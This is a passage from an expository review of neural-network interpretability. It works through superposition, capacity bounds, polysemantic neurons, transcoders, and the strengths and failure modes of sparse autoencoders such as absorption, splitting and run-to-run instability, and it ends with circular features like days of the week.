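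Larger versions behaved similarly. With 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features were the first to share directions, while the most important had their own dimensions until the features became very rare. The arrangements changed abruptly. Trained models often grouped their features into regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues caution that this neat geometry may be partly peculiar to the toy model. But the experiment does show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are rare and the decoder has a ReLU.

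### Two small cases worked exactly

Take again the single number that stores two yes-or-no features with opposite signs, h = f₁ − f₂. If each feature is independently present with probability p, the ReLU decoder fails with probability p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the share of it that the decoder accounts for is

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder's R² stays at ½ because it equals the squared correlation between f₁ and h, and each feature contributes half the variance of h at every p.

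Sharing a neuron between two features is often better than leaving one out. With sharing, the ReLU decoder's expected squared error over the two features is 2p². If the neuron stores only f₁ and the decoder always guesses the average for f₂, the expected error is p(1 − p). Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below ⅓. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.0099 without it.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

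w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so recovery is exact at every strength. If all three features are active at the same strength, their directions add up to (0, 0), which is also the activation for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

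With two features active at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU decoder identifies the right features at half their strength. A better decoder can recover the full strengths by finding the nonnegative combination with the smallest total that produces the same activation. The possible combinations are (1 + s, 1 + s, s) for any s of 0 or more. Their total, 2 + 3s, is smallest at s = 0, which gives the correct answer, (1, 1, 0). This decoder relies on few features being active, and when all three are active at strength 1 it wrongly returns (0, 0, 0).

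### How much the directions must overlap

For any n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total overlap:

sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j ≥ n(n − d)/d

To prove this, we can put the dot products in an n by n table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of them can be nonzero, because the vectors have only d dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when these d eigenvalues all equal n/d, which gives d·(n/d)² = n²/d. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, so they add up to at least n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d.

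A layer of width d = 4,096 with n = 65,536 features has 16 features per dimension. The squared overlaps between features then total at least 65,536 × 15 = 983,040. Divided among nearly 4.3 billion ordered pairs, this minimum gives an average squared overlap of 0.00023 and a typical overlap of 0.015. Random directions in this space have a typical overlap of 0.016, so even the best arrangement reduces it only slightly.

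Suppose 50 features are active at strength 1. A reading along an inactive feature's direction picks up a small overlap from each of them. If the signs of these overlaps vary independently, they partly cancel, and the typical interference is √50 × 0.015, or about 0.11. This is small next to the 1 that an active feature contributes, but the layer has 65,486 inactive features that could be misread. If the interference follows a bell curve, about one input in ten will have an inactive feature that reads above 0.5. With 100 active features, the typical interference rises only to 0.15, but about 31 inactive features will read above 0.5 on each input. The number of features a layer can usefully hold therefore depends strongly on how many are active at once.

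### Capacity depends on the decoder

Interference can also be much worse than typical. If all 50 active features overlapped a given feature by about +0.015, they would add 0.76 to its reading. A linear decoder that must work for every combination of k active features has to allow for such cases, so keeping its error below ε requires every overlap to be below about ε/k. Overlaps shrink only as 1/√d, so the width d has to grow roughly as k².

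*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that better probes can do little to avoid this, even though a probe need not point along its feature's own direction. A width proportional to k²·log n is enough, and a width of about (k²/log k)·log(n/k) is necessary whatever probes and directions the designer chooses. The proof uses a table of every probe's response to every feature, with entries close to 1 on the diagonal. A table built from d dimensions has rank at most d, and a low-rank table with such a diagonal must have large entries elsewhere. The same is true of every large subset of the features, so the table has many large off-diagonal entries, and some probe must respond strongly to many other features. At least half of those responses have the same sign, so they add up when the corresponding features are active together.

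This result barely changes if each probe also has a constant and an activation function. The ReLU's success on the opposite pair is consistent with this, because that decoder's error is small only on average. It fails whenever both features are present, and the theorem requires probes to work in every case.

The requirement is much lower if rare failures are acceptable. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes one set of k active features and draws all the directions at random. Without noise, every reading is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

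d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

The width now grows in proportion to k instead of k². For n = 65,536, an allowed error of 0.5 and a failure rate of one in ten, the two kinds of guarantee require these widths:

| Active features | Width that suffices for every combination | Width that suffices for a fixed combination, nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,400 | 560 |
| 10 | 17,700 | 1,130 |
| 50 | 65,536 | 5,600 |

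The middle column requires every overlap to be at most 0.5/k. With 50 active features, keeping directions this close to perpendicular would take about 440,000 dimensions, far more than the 65,536 needed to give each feature its own. The right-hand column is more relevant to a network that only has to do well on most inputs, but it makes the strong assumption that directions are random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. The overlap then helps when both are present but makes "Christmas in July" harder to read.

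Sparse optimization covers every combination of active features with less width. It finds the feature strengths with the smallest total that reproduce the whole activation, as in the case of three directions with two active. This replaces reading each feature with a separate weighted sum. With suitable directions, it exactly recovers any combination of k active features out of n at a width proportional to k·log(n/k). For 50 active features out of 65,536, k·ln(n/k) is about 360, so the width is about 360 times a constant.

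The drawback is that this takes a search. The next layer of a network starts with weighted sums, so features that only a search can recover aren't available to it in a single step. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out this kind of iterative decoding. A language model could therefore in principle store features more densely than a linear probe can read, though the proof doesn't show that trained models do so.

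### Computing features takes more width than storing them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, such as "French and legal" from "French" and "legal". Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. If only a few features are active at a time, storing n of them takes a width proportional to log n. Computing n of them takes at least about √(n·log n) neurons if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes them with about √n·log n neurons, so the lower bound is nearly tight. The bound implies that a network of N neurons can compute at most about N²/log N features, whereas the number it can store grows exponentially with N.

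The argument is based on the number of different tasks the weights must be able to specify. Suppose one network design must be able to output n features in any order, with the weights determining the order. There are n! orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(n!) bits, which is about 954,000 bits for n = 65,536. Two layers of N neurons have N² weights between them, so at one bit per weight N must be at least 977. Quadrupling the number of features roughly doubles the minimum N, while log₂ n, which governs storage, rises only from 16 to 18.

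Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to a design that can perform every task in a family. A particular task may need fewer neurons. Adler and Shavit's construction assumes that only a small, fixed number of input features are active, and the number of neurons it requires rises steeply as more features are active.

Shi and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether training finds such shared computations. In 2025 Braun and others trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to each of 100 rare features. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and others then showed that the set-up also rewarded a linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without it. On a clean version of the task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that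 training with squared error produced a network that handled half the features and dropped the others. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In this task, therefore, the choice of loss determined whether the network computed in superposition.

Even if a probe finds a feature such as "French and legal" in a layer, the layer may never have learned to compute it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a linear decoder can read the "and" of every pair of features from a suitable random layer.

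### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but rotation also produces them, and the starting point of training can too, so they are not evidence of superposition on their own. Shi and colleagues describe models by Lecomte and others that had at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. The random initial weights happened to favour the same neuron for several features, and that neuron kept responding to all of them because of noise or a penalty that encourages few active neurons. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a large trained network.

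Some apparent mixing comes from how researchers define a meaning. A neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "savings bank" looks polysemantic if the two meanings are counted separately, but it may just detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested this in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* with 407 ambiguous words and nine language models of 110 million to 70 billion weights. In every model, neuron activity was more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

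Some of the polysemanticity that researchers report comes from neurons that detect particular words, but there is no good estimate of how much. Among pairs of inputs with ambiguous words that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons, about 57% shared a word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the usual polysemanticity score for word detection in GPT-2, only 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one middle layer lost the label, and about 10% on average across layers. They regard this as a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 clearest detectors for each word.

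### Neurons in disguise

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) presents a more serious challenge to the view that neurons are the wrong units to interpret. It studies the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a transformer layer that contains its neurons. An MLP reads the residual stream, computes a longer list of neuron values with an elementwise function, and adds a weighted sum of them back to the stream. Because these neurons seemed too mixed to interpret, many researchers replaced them with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate what the MLP computes. A transcoder's latents are meant to be less mixed than the neurons, but the paper found that many of them are close copies of single neurons.

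Each latent and each neuron has one direction that it reads from the residual stream and one that it writes back. Neurons in these models can take positive or negative values and respond to different inputs for each sign, so Shabalin and Piotrowski counted each neuron as two. They classed a latent as a neuron copy if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. Two random directions in a stream of width 2,560 typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so such matches don't occur by chance.

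They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. These are the results for Google's Gemma 3 models two-thirds of the way through the network, with a threshold of 0.6 and transcoders of about 262,000 latents:

| Weights in the model | Neuron copies among all latents | Neuron copies among latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% |
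| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The copies account for most of the activity because they are active more than ten times as often as other latents. Their share of activations ranged from 47 to 58% at the same depth in four Qwen models, but was close to zero in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. The values in the middle column rise partly because the larger models have more neurons to copy while the transcoder stays the same size.

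Copying a neuron is an easy way to imitate an MLP, whatever the neuron means, so these figures alone don't show that neurons are good units. They do raise doubts about the latents that aren't copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for latents that appeared in both. The MLP has 20,480 neurons, counting each sign separately. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 appeared in both transcoders, and 7,600 of these were neuron copies. With a million latents, about 30 times as many, the number that appeared in both only roughly doubled, to 22,000, and slightly under half of these were neuron copies.

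Another test used the Jacobian, the matrix describing how a small change in the MLP's input changes its output. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron copies alone gave about the same similarity, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. In some transcoders, many of these remaining latents had stayed close to their random starting directions, though in one trained differently, most of the active ones had moved far from theirs. Most of what the transcoders reproduced of the MLP's local behaviour therefore came from directions the MLP already had.

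Copies can also affect the model's answers. Earlier work had traced addition in an 8-billion-weight Llama model to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found copies of these neurons in three transcoders, and removing the copies' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The neurons are still not monosemantic. To measure how distinct their meanings are, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two neurons and asked which neuron an extra excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range of activation strengths. Interference would produce roughly this pattern, because a neuron would respond strongly to one feature and more weakly to others that overlap with it, but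 the study doesn't test that explanation. A neuron's weaker activations also formed several coherent groups, so they were not just noise.

Transcoders did find some specific features that single neurons lacked. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and selected the latent and the neuron that best detected each one. In 75.6% of cases, the input that most strongly activated the selected latent contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", no neuron in the layer they examined represented only red. Three polysemantic neurons were active together, and some latents isolated "red" by combining two to four neurons. The study used models without conversational training and mostly English text. It covered the more strongly active neurons, so it does not show how much meaning the weaker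 activations carry.

Superposition would remain even if every neuron were perfectly monosemantic. The MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and writes to a residual stream of width 2,560. With one feature per neuron, the stream would receive four feature directions per dimension. By the overlap bound, those directions would typically have cosines of at least 0.017 with each other. The stream also has no preferred axes along which to look for them.

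## Recovering features with sparse autoencoders, and why the answer is not unique

When features outnumber dimensions, no choice of axes separates them all, and a probe finds only a property that someone has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and is trained to find all the feature directions at once. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and can rebuild every activation vector from a few entries at a time. The method assumes that only a few features are active on any input.

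### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE first computes one number, called a latent, for each entry in the dictionary. This step is the encoder:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here h is the activation vector, and eᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and constant of latent i. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions v, plus a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

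Papers on SAEs usually call this second step the decoder, although the encoder reads the feature values from the activation. If the method works, each vᵢ is the direction of one feature and zᵢ is that feature's value.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the average, over many activations, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. The dictionary directions have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

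Suppose an SAE has found the three directions, 120 degrees apart, from the earlier example of a layer of width 2. For the activation (2, 0), the latents (2, 0, 0) give an exact reconstruction and a penalty of 2λ. Lowering the active latent to 2 − s adds an error of s² but reduces the penalty by λs, so the loss is lowest at s = λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best value for the latent is 1.9. The penalty therefore makes active latents slightly too small, an effect called shrinkage.

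Newer designs avoid shrinkage by controlling sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to 0. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and leaves values above it unchanged.

SAEs can be large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights. The layer has 2,304 dimensions and each dictionary has 73,728 entries, so each SAE has about 340 million weights. Each was trained on 500 million tokens and used between 80 and 320 latents per token.

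### What the dictionaries contain

Some dictionaries are far larger. Shi and colleagues list one with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection has more than 400 dictionaries, and training them took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Researchers choose these sizes, so the numbers don't show how many features a model has. According to the Gemma Scope release, many latents probably overlap.

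Many latents have a recognizable meaning. Early SAEs on small models had latents for DNA sequences and legal terms, and the Claude dictionaries have latents that respond to flattery, deception and security flaws in code. When researchers fixed some of these latents at chosen values, Claude's output changed in ways that matched the labels. The researchers selected which successes to report and tuned the strengths by hand.

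Board games provide a stricter test of SAEs because the properties to look for are known. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that Adam Karvonen and others trained in 2024 on a network that had learned chess from lists of moves. Karvonen's team could rebuild the board from the most precise latents with a score of 0.85 out of 1. SAEs trained on an untrained copy of the network scored 0.01, so the latents reflected something the network had learned. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the SAEs had missed some of it. Probes also tend to do better than SAEs on language models when the concept is known in advance, even with scarce data or noisy labels. But an SAE can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

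### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

To check whether SAEs find the right directions, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity, and counted a direction as found if some dictionary entry had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the true directions and the other three found only 7 to 9%. The directions the SAEs found belonged almost entirely to the most common features.

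This test is hard because random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so 20 active features of strength about 1 cause interference of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45. The interference was only 0.11 in the earlier example of 50 active features at width 4,096, so SAEs on wide layers may recover more. The test still shows that a reconstruction score doesn't measure how many features an SAE has found, since TopK and the other designs scored about the same.

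### Absorption

A wrong dictionary sometimes has a lower loss than the right one. For example, two features might have perpendicular directions of length 1, w₁ for "starts with S" and w₂ for "is the word *short*". The second never occurs without the first. The activation is w₁ for "sun" and w₁ + w₂ for "short". The right dictionary contains w₁ and w₂, and both latents equal 1 for "short".

Now move a share δ of feature 1 into latent 2. The second dictionary entry becomes w₂ + δw₁, and the first latent's encoder weights become w₁ − δw₂, so that it gives 1 − δ for "short". The reconstruction is

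(1 − δ)·w₁ + 1·(w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

which is exact for every δ. The penalty, however, falls:

| Share moved (δ) | Latents for "sun" | Latents for "short" | Penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2λ |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 1.5λ |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | λ |

At δ = 1, the "starts with S" latent is inactive for a word that starts with S. Rescaling the second entry to length 1 raises its latent to 1.41, which is still less than the faithful dictionary's total of 2. Superposition does not cause this, because the two directions are perpendicular.

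Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and showed that training produces it. They trained an SAE with four latents on activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

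Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other latent did. Removing all of it except its component along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

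Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in all the language-model SAEs they tested, and more in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35. These rates cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by hand. Chanin and colleagues expect their measure to underestimate absorption, because it counts only cases where a single latent takes over completely.

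Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent as a detector. If they check the "starts with S" latent on its strongest examples, they will find only words that start with S and won't see which ones the latent misses. One remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest, so the general latents must represent their features without the specialized ones. In Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered the explained variance by two percentage points. The method imposes a hierarchy on the latents whether or not the network uses one.

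### Splitting

A wider dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. In one Gemma SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with "L" and tokens starting with "l". This kind of splitting does little harm, because the two latents together still identify the letter.

An SAE can split a feature that has no finer parts, so a split does not show that the network itself has the finer features. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". One property the model uses is which name comes first. SAEs trained on these sentences split this yes-or-no property across ten or more latents, each active on a small group of sentences with nothing obvious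 in common.

Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data that formed two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The only real feature is which cloud a point belongs to. Yet an SAE with 1,000 suitably random latents had a lower loss than the best SAE with two latents, even with unlimited data. The extra latents can probably reconstruct some of the random scatter within each cloud, which lowers the loss even though the scatter means nothing.

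Narrow dictionaries instead merge features that tend to occur together, so each width gives a different list of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether any of these lists could be the definitive one. Adding some latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved the smaller one, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. A second SAE, trained on the directions in a large dictionary instead of on activations, broke many of them down into combinations of more general directions. Chanin and colleagues give the example of an "Einstein" latent that splits into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Shi and colleagues report that this second SAE explained 55% of the variance of 49,152 directions, using about four components for each. This SAE used only the dictionary's weights, so its results do not show that GPT-2 builds "Einstein"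 from these parts.

### Two training runs, two dictionaries

Even at a fixed width, the features an SAE learns depend on its random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the dictionary directions, and called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

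Leask's study included a similar check on two small dictionaries, with a very different result:

| Study | Network | Latents | Design | What had to match | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask | GPT-2 | 3,072 | ReLU | Direction | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | TopK | Direction and encoder weights | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | TopK | Direction and encoder weights | 30% |

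Both studies used a cosine threshold of 0.7, so the threshold can't explain the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched latents barely changed when they paired each latent with its nearest neighbour instead of forcing one-to-one pairs. They also required the encoder weights to match, which may have lowered their figures, but probably not by much, since latents with similar directions usually had similar encoder weights.

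Dictionary size and SAE design are more plausible explanations. The Llama dictionary is about 43 times as large as Leask's, and in Pythia the overlap between runs fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or allowed more to be active at once. Overlap rose with longer training, and in GPT-2 it was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones. The model and the layer also differed, and the studies do not separate the effects of all these factors. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a similar dictionary size and found about 31% of the latents in both runs, which is consistent with the lower figures.

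Some latents that appear in only one run are still interpretable. One such latent in Pythia responded to articles and similar words in formal legal text, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91. The most similar latent in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.27. With nine runs, about 35% of latents still appeared in just one. A single dictionary therefore misses many interpretable latents that another run would have found.

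Two dictionaries can disagree about directions but still describe the same part of the feature space. Suppose one run learns the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔)

These vectors are also perpendicular and of length 1, and they span the same three-dimensional space. But no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so at a matching threshold of 0.7 the two runs share no features.

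Shi and colleagues describe 2026 work by Gerasimov and others that found something similar in trained SAEs. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the output, while the unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The unstable latents' directions changed from run to run but were concentrated in subspaces that reappeared. In such cases, the subspace may be the right thing to interpret, rather than the individual directions. It is less clear how far the finding extends, because stability depends on the training objective, and some SAEs agree only because they started from the same weights.

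Two latents with matching directions may be active on different inputs, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this with two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution, separately removed that of its match from another run, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Across three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size, 12 to 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. So learned latents from different runs can have similar effects on the output, but how often they do varies greatly.

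### Random directions can look meaningful

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by standard scores. For one of these, automated interpretability, a language model reads the texts that most activate a latent and writes a description. A second model then uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when much of it is random. SAEs with constrained random parts scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

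Their controls differ in how much they leave to training. One fixes the dictionary's directions at random values and another fixes the encoder's weights. The mildest starts the directions at random and lets them move, as long as they keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
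|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately the single best latent classifies a property such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can change one fact in the model's output without changing related ones, such as placing Paris in Japan without changing the language Parisians speak.

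No single control matches the trained SAE on every measure. The near-ties in interpretability and editing come from the mildest control, and with a fixed random encoder only about 30% of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. The mildest control also leaves a lot of room for learning. A random direction r can become 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction perpendicular to r, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, compared with a typical cosine of 0.02 between two random directions in this layer. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine with r from 0.8 to 0.95, which limits the cosine with a real feature to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the concept detection score only to 0.64. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own directions.

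A more demanding causal test did distinguish trained directions from random ones. In the task with Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues tried to change one fact in GPT-2's activations, such as which name comes first, by swapping a few latents. They checked whether the model then gave the same answer as when they replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence where that fact was different. With a dictionary they had built from labelled examples, swapping one entry for another gave the same answer more than 80% of the time. SAEs trained on sentences of this kind could make some of the edits by changing two to six latents. SAEs with random directions, trained on the same sentences, did much worse.

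In the same test, SAEs trained on general text did no better than the random-direction SAEs, and it often took changes to 32 or more of their latents to produce a noticeable effect. This may be partly because Makelov and colleagues spent less effort tuning them. Still, most published dictionaries are trained on general text, so success on a narrow task doesn't show that those dictionaries work equally well.

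People can also see meaning in random directions, as a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others found. Shi and colleagues report that people in the study who read the sentences with the highest values found a pattern for 80% of the coordinates in the language model BERT and for 82% of random directions, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sets of sentences. The sentences with the most extreme values along any direction tend to come from the same region of the feature space, where neighbouring sentences are alike. They therefore have a property in common, but it need not be a feature that the network stores along that direction. One coordinate appeared to have three incompatible meanings when tested on three collections of text. Testing a description on a different collection is an easy way to catch such errors.

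### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly. The remainder, h − ĥ, shrinks as the dictionary grows, but apparently not to zero. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and others fitted in 2025 to SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, which gives the unexplained share of the variance for a dictionary of M latents:

0.186 + 2.708·M^(−0.317)

By this formula, 16,000 latents leave about 31% unexplained, 131,000 leave 25% and a million leave 22%. The 18.6% limit is extrapolated beyond the dictionaries that were measured, so it isn't a proven minimum.

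The remainder is partly predictable from the activation. Engels and others predicted it with a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Depending on the SAE, this accounted for 15 to 72% of the variation, averaged over the remainder's coordinates. Predictions of the remainder's squared length accounted for 70 to 95%. Larger dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. When Engels and others replaced the model's activations with versions missing part of the remainder, both the predictable and unpredictable parts affected next-token predictions, roughly in proportion to their size.

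Several things could produce such a remainder:

- Features may be too rare or too weak for the SAE to learn. In one part of GPT-2 that stored two names, Makelov and colleagues' SAEs learned latents for many values of one name but few for the other, whose directions were slightly shorter. Weakening the stronger name's features let the SAEs find more of the other's.
- Some features may be active on nearly every input. A latent for such a feature would incur the sparsity penalty every time, so it can be cheaper to leave the feature out.
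- Shrinkage makes even correctly identified features too small in the reconstruction.
- Features that follow a curve need many dictionary entries to approximate them.

Part of the activation may also have no sparse structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and others that compared GPT-2's activations with random data of the same dimension. The part of the fitted error that depends on the dictionary size M fell as M^(−0.26) for GPT-2 but only as M^(−0.04) for random data. Making the dictionary 16 times as large would therefore halve this part of the error for GPT-2 but cut it by only about a tenth for random data. If activations contain a component like the random data, larger dictionaries will do little to reduce the error it causes.

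### When recovery is guaranteed

Under some conditions, sparse methods are guaranteed to find the true features. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines two theories to describe how this could work. The first is identifiability theory, which concerns when data determine their hidden causes. According to this theory, networks trained to classify can recover the features behind their inputs up to linear mixing, so that h = Wf for some unknown matrix W. The second is compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, which gives guarantees for separating the mixed features. The last step is to test whether the separated features correspond to concepts that people recognize.

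If W is known, the features can be recovered under the conditions given earlier for sparse optimization: few active features, enough width and suitable directions. An SAE also has to learn W, which requires the features to occur in enough different combinations. The example of "short" doesn't meet this requirement. The dictionaries {w₁, w₂} and {w₁, w₁ + w₂} both reproduce every activation exactly, so more data of the same kind can't be used to choose between them, and the sparsity penalty is lower for the second, which is wrong. An activation containing only feature 2 would rule out the second dictionary, because no sum of w₁ and w₁ + w₂ with nonnegative weights equals w₂.

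Guarantees for sparse optimization don't automatically apply to SAEs, because an SAE's encoder computes its latents in a single step instead of searching for the best combination. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Chen and others that a modified SAE recovers the features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. They also cite an analysis by Cui and others in which the best possible SAE recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse.

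Real activations probably violate several of these conditions. Many properties in language occur only alongside a more general one, and the remainder may contain parts that are not sparse. A useful guarantee would have to hold despite such violations. Shi and colleagues point out that finding a latent with a recognizable label is not evidence that the conditions hold.

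## Features that form curves and surfaces

Sparse dictionaries give every feature one direction and one strength. Days of the week fit this format badly because they repeat. On a single line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. In a plane, the seven days can lie evenly spaced around a circle, with day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each day is 0.87 away from the days before and after it, and 1.95 away from the two days farthest from it. Adding days becomes a rotation of 51.4 degrees per day, so Saturday plus two days gives Monday without a special rule for the end of the week.

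### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible, and so doesn't need them, if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be two independent features, and dog breeds several features that never occur together. A circle can't be split in either way. Its coordinates depend on each other because their squares add up to 1. If they were never active together, one of them would have to be zero for most of the seven days of the week, but no straight line passes through more than two of the days.

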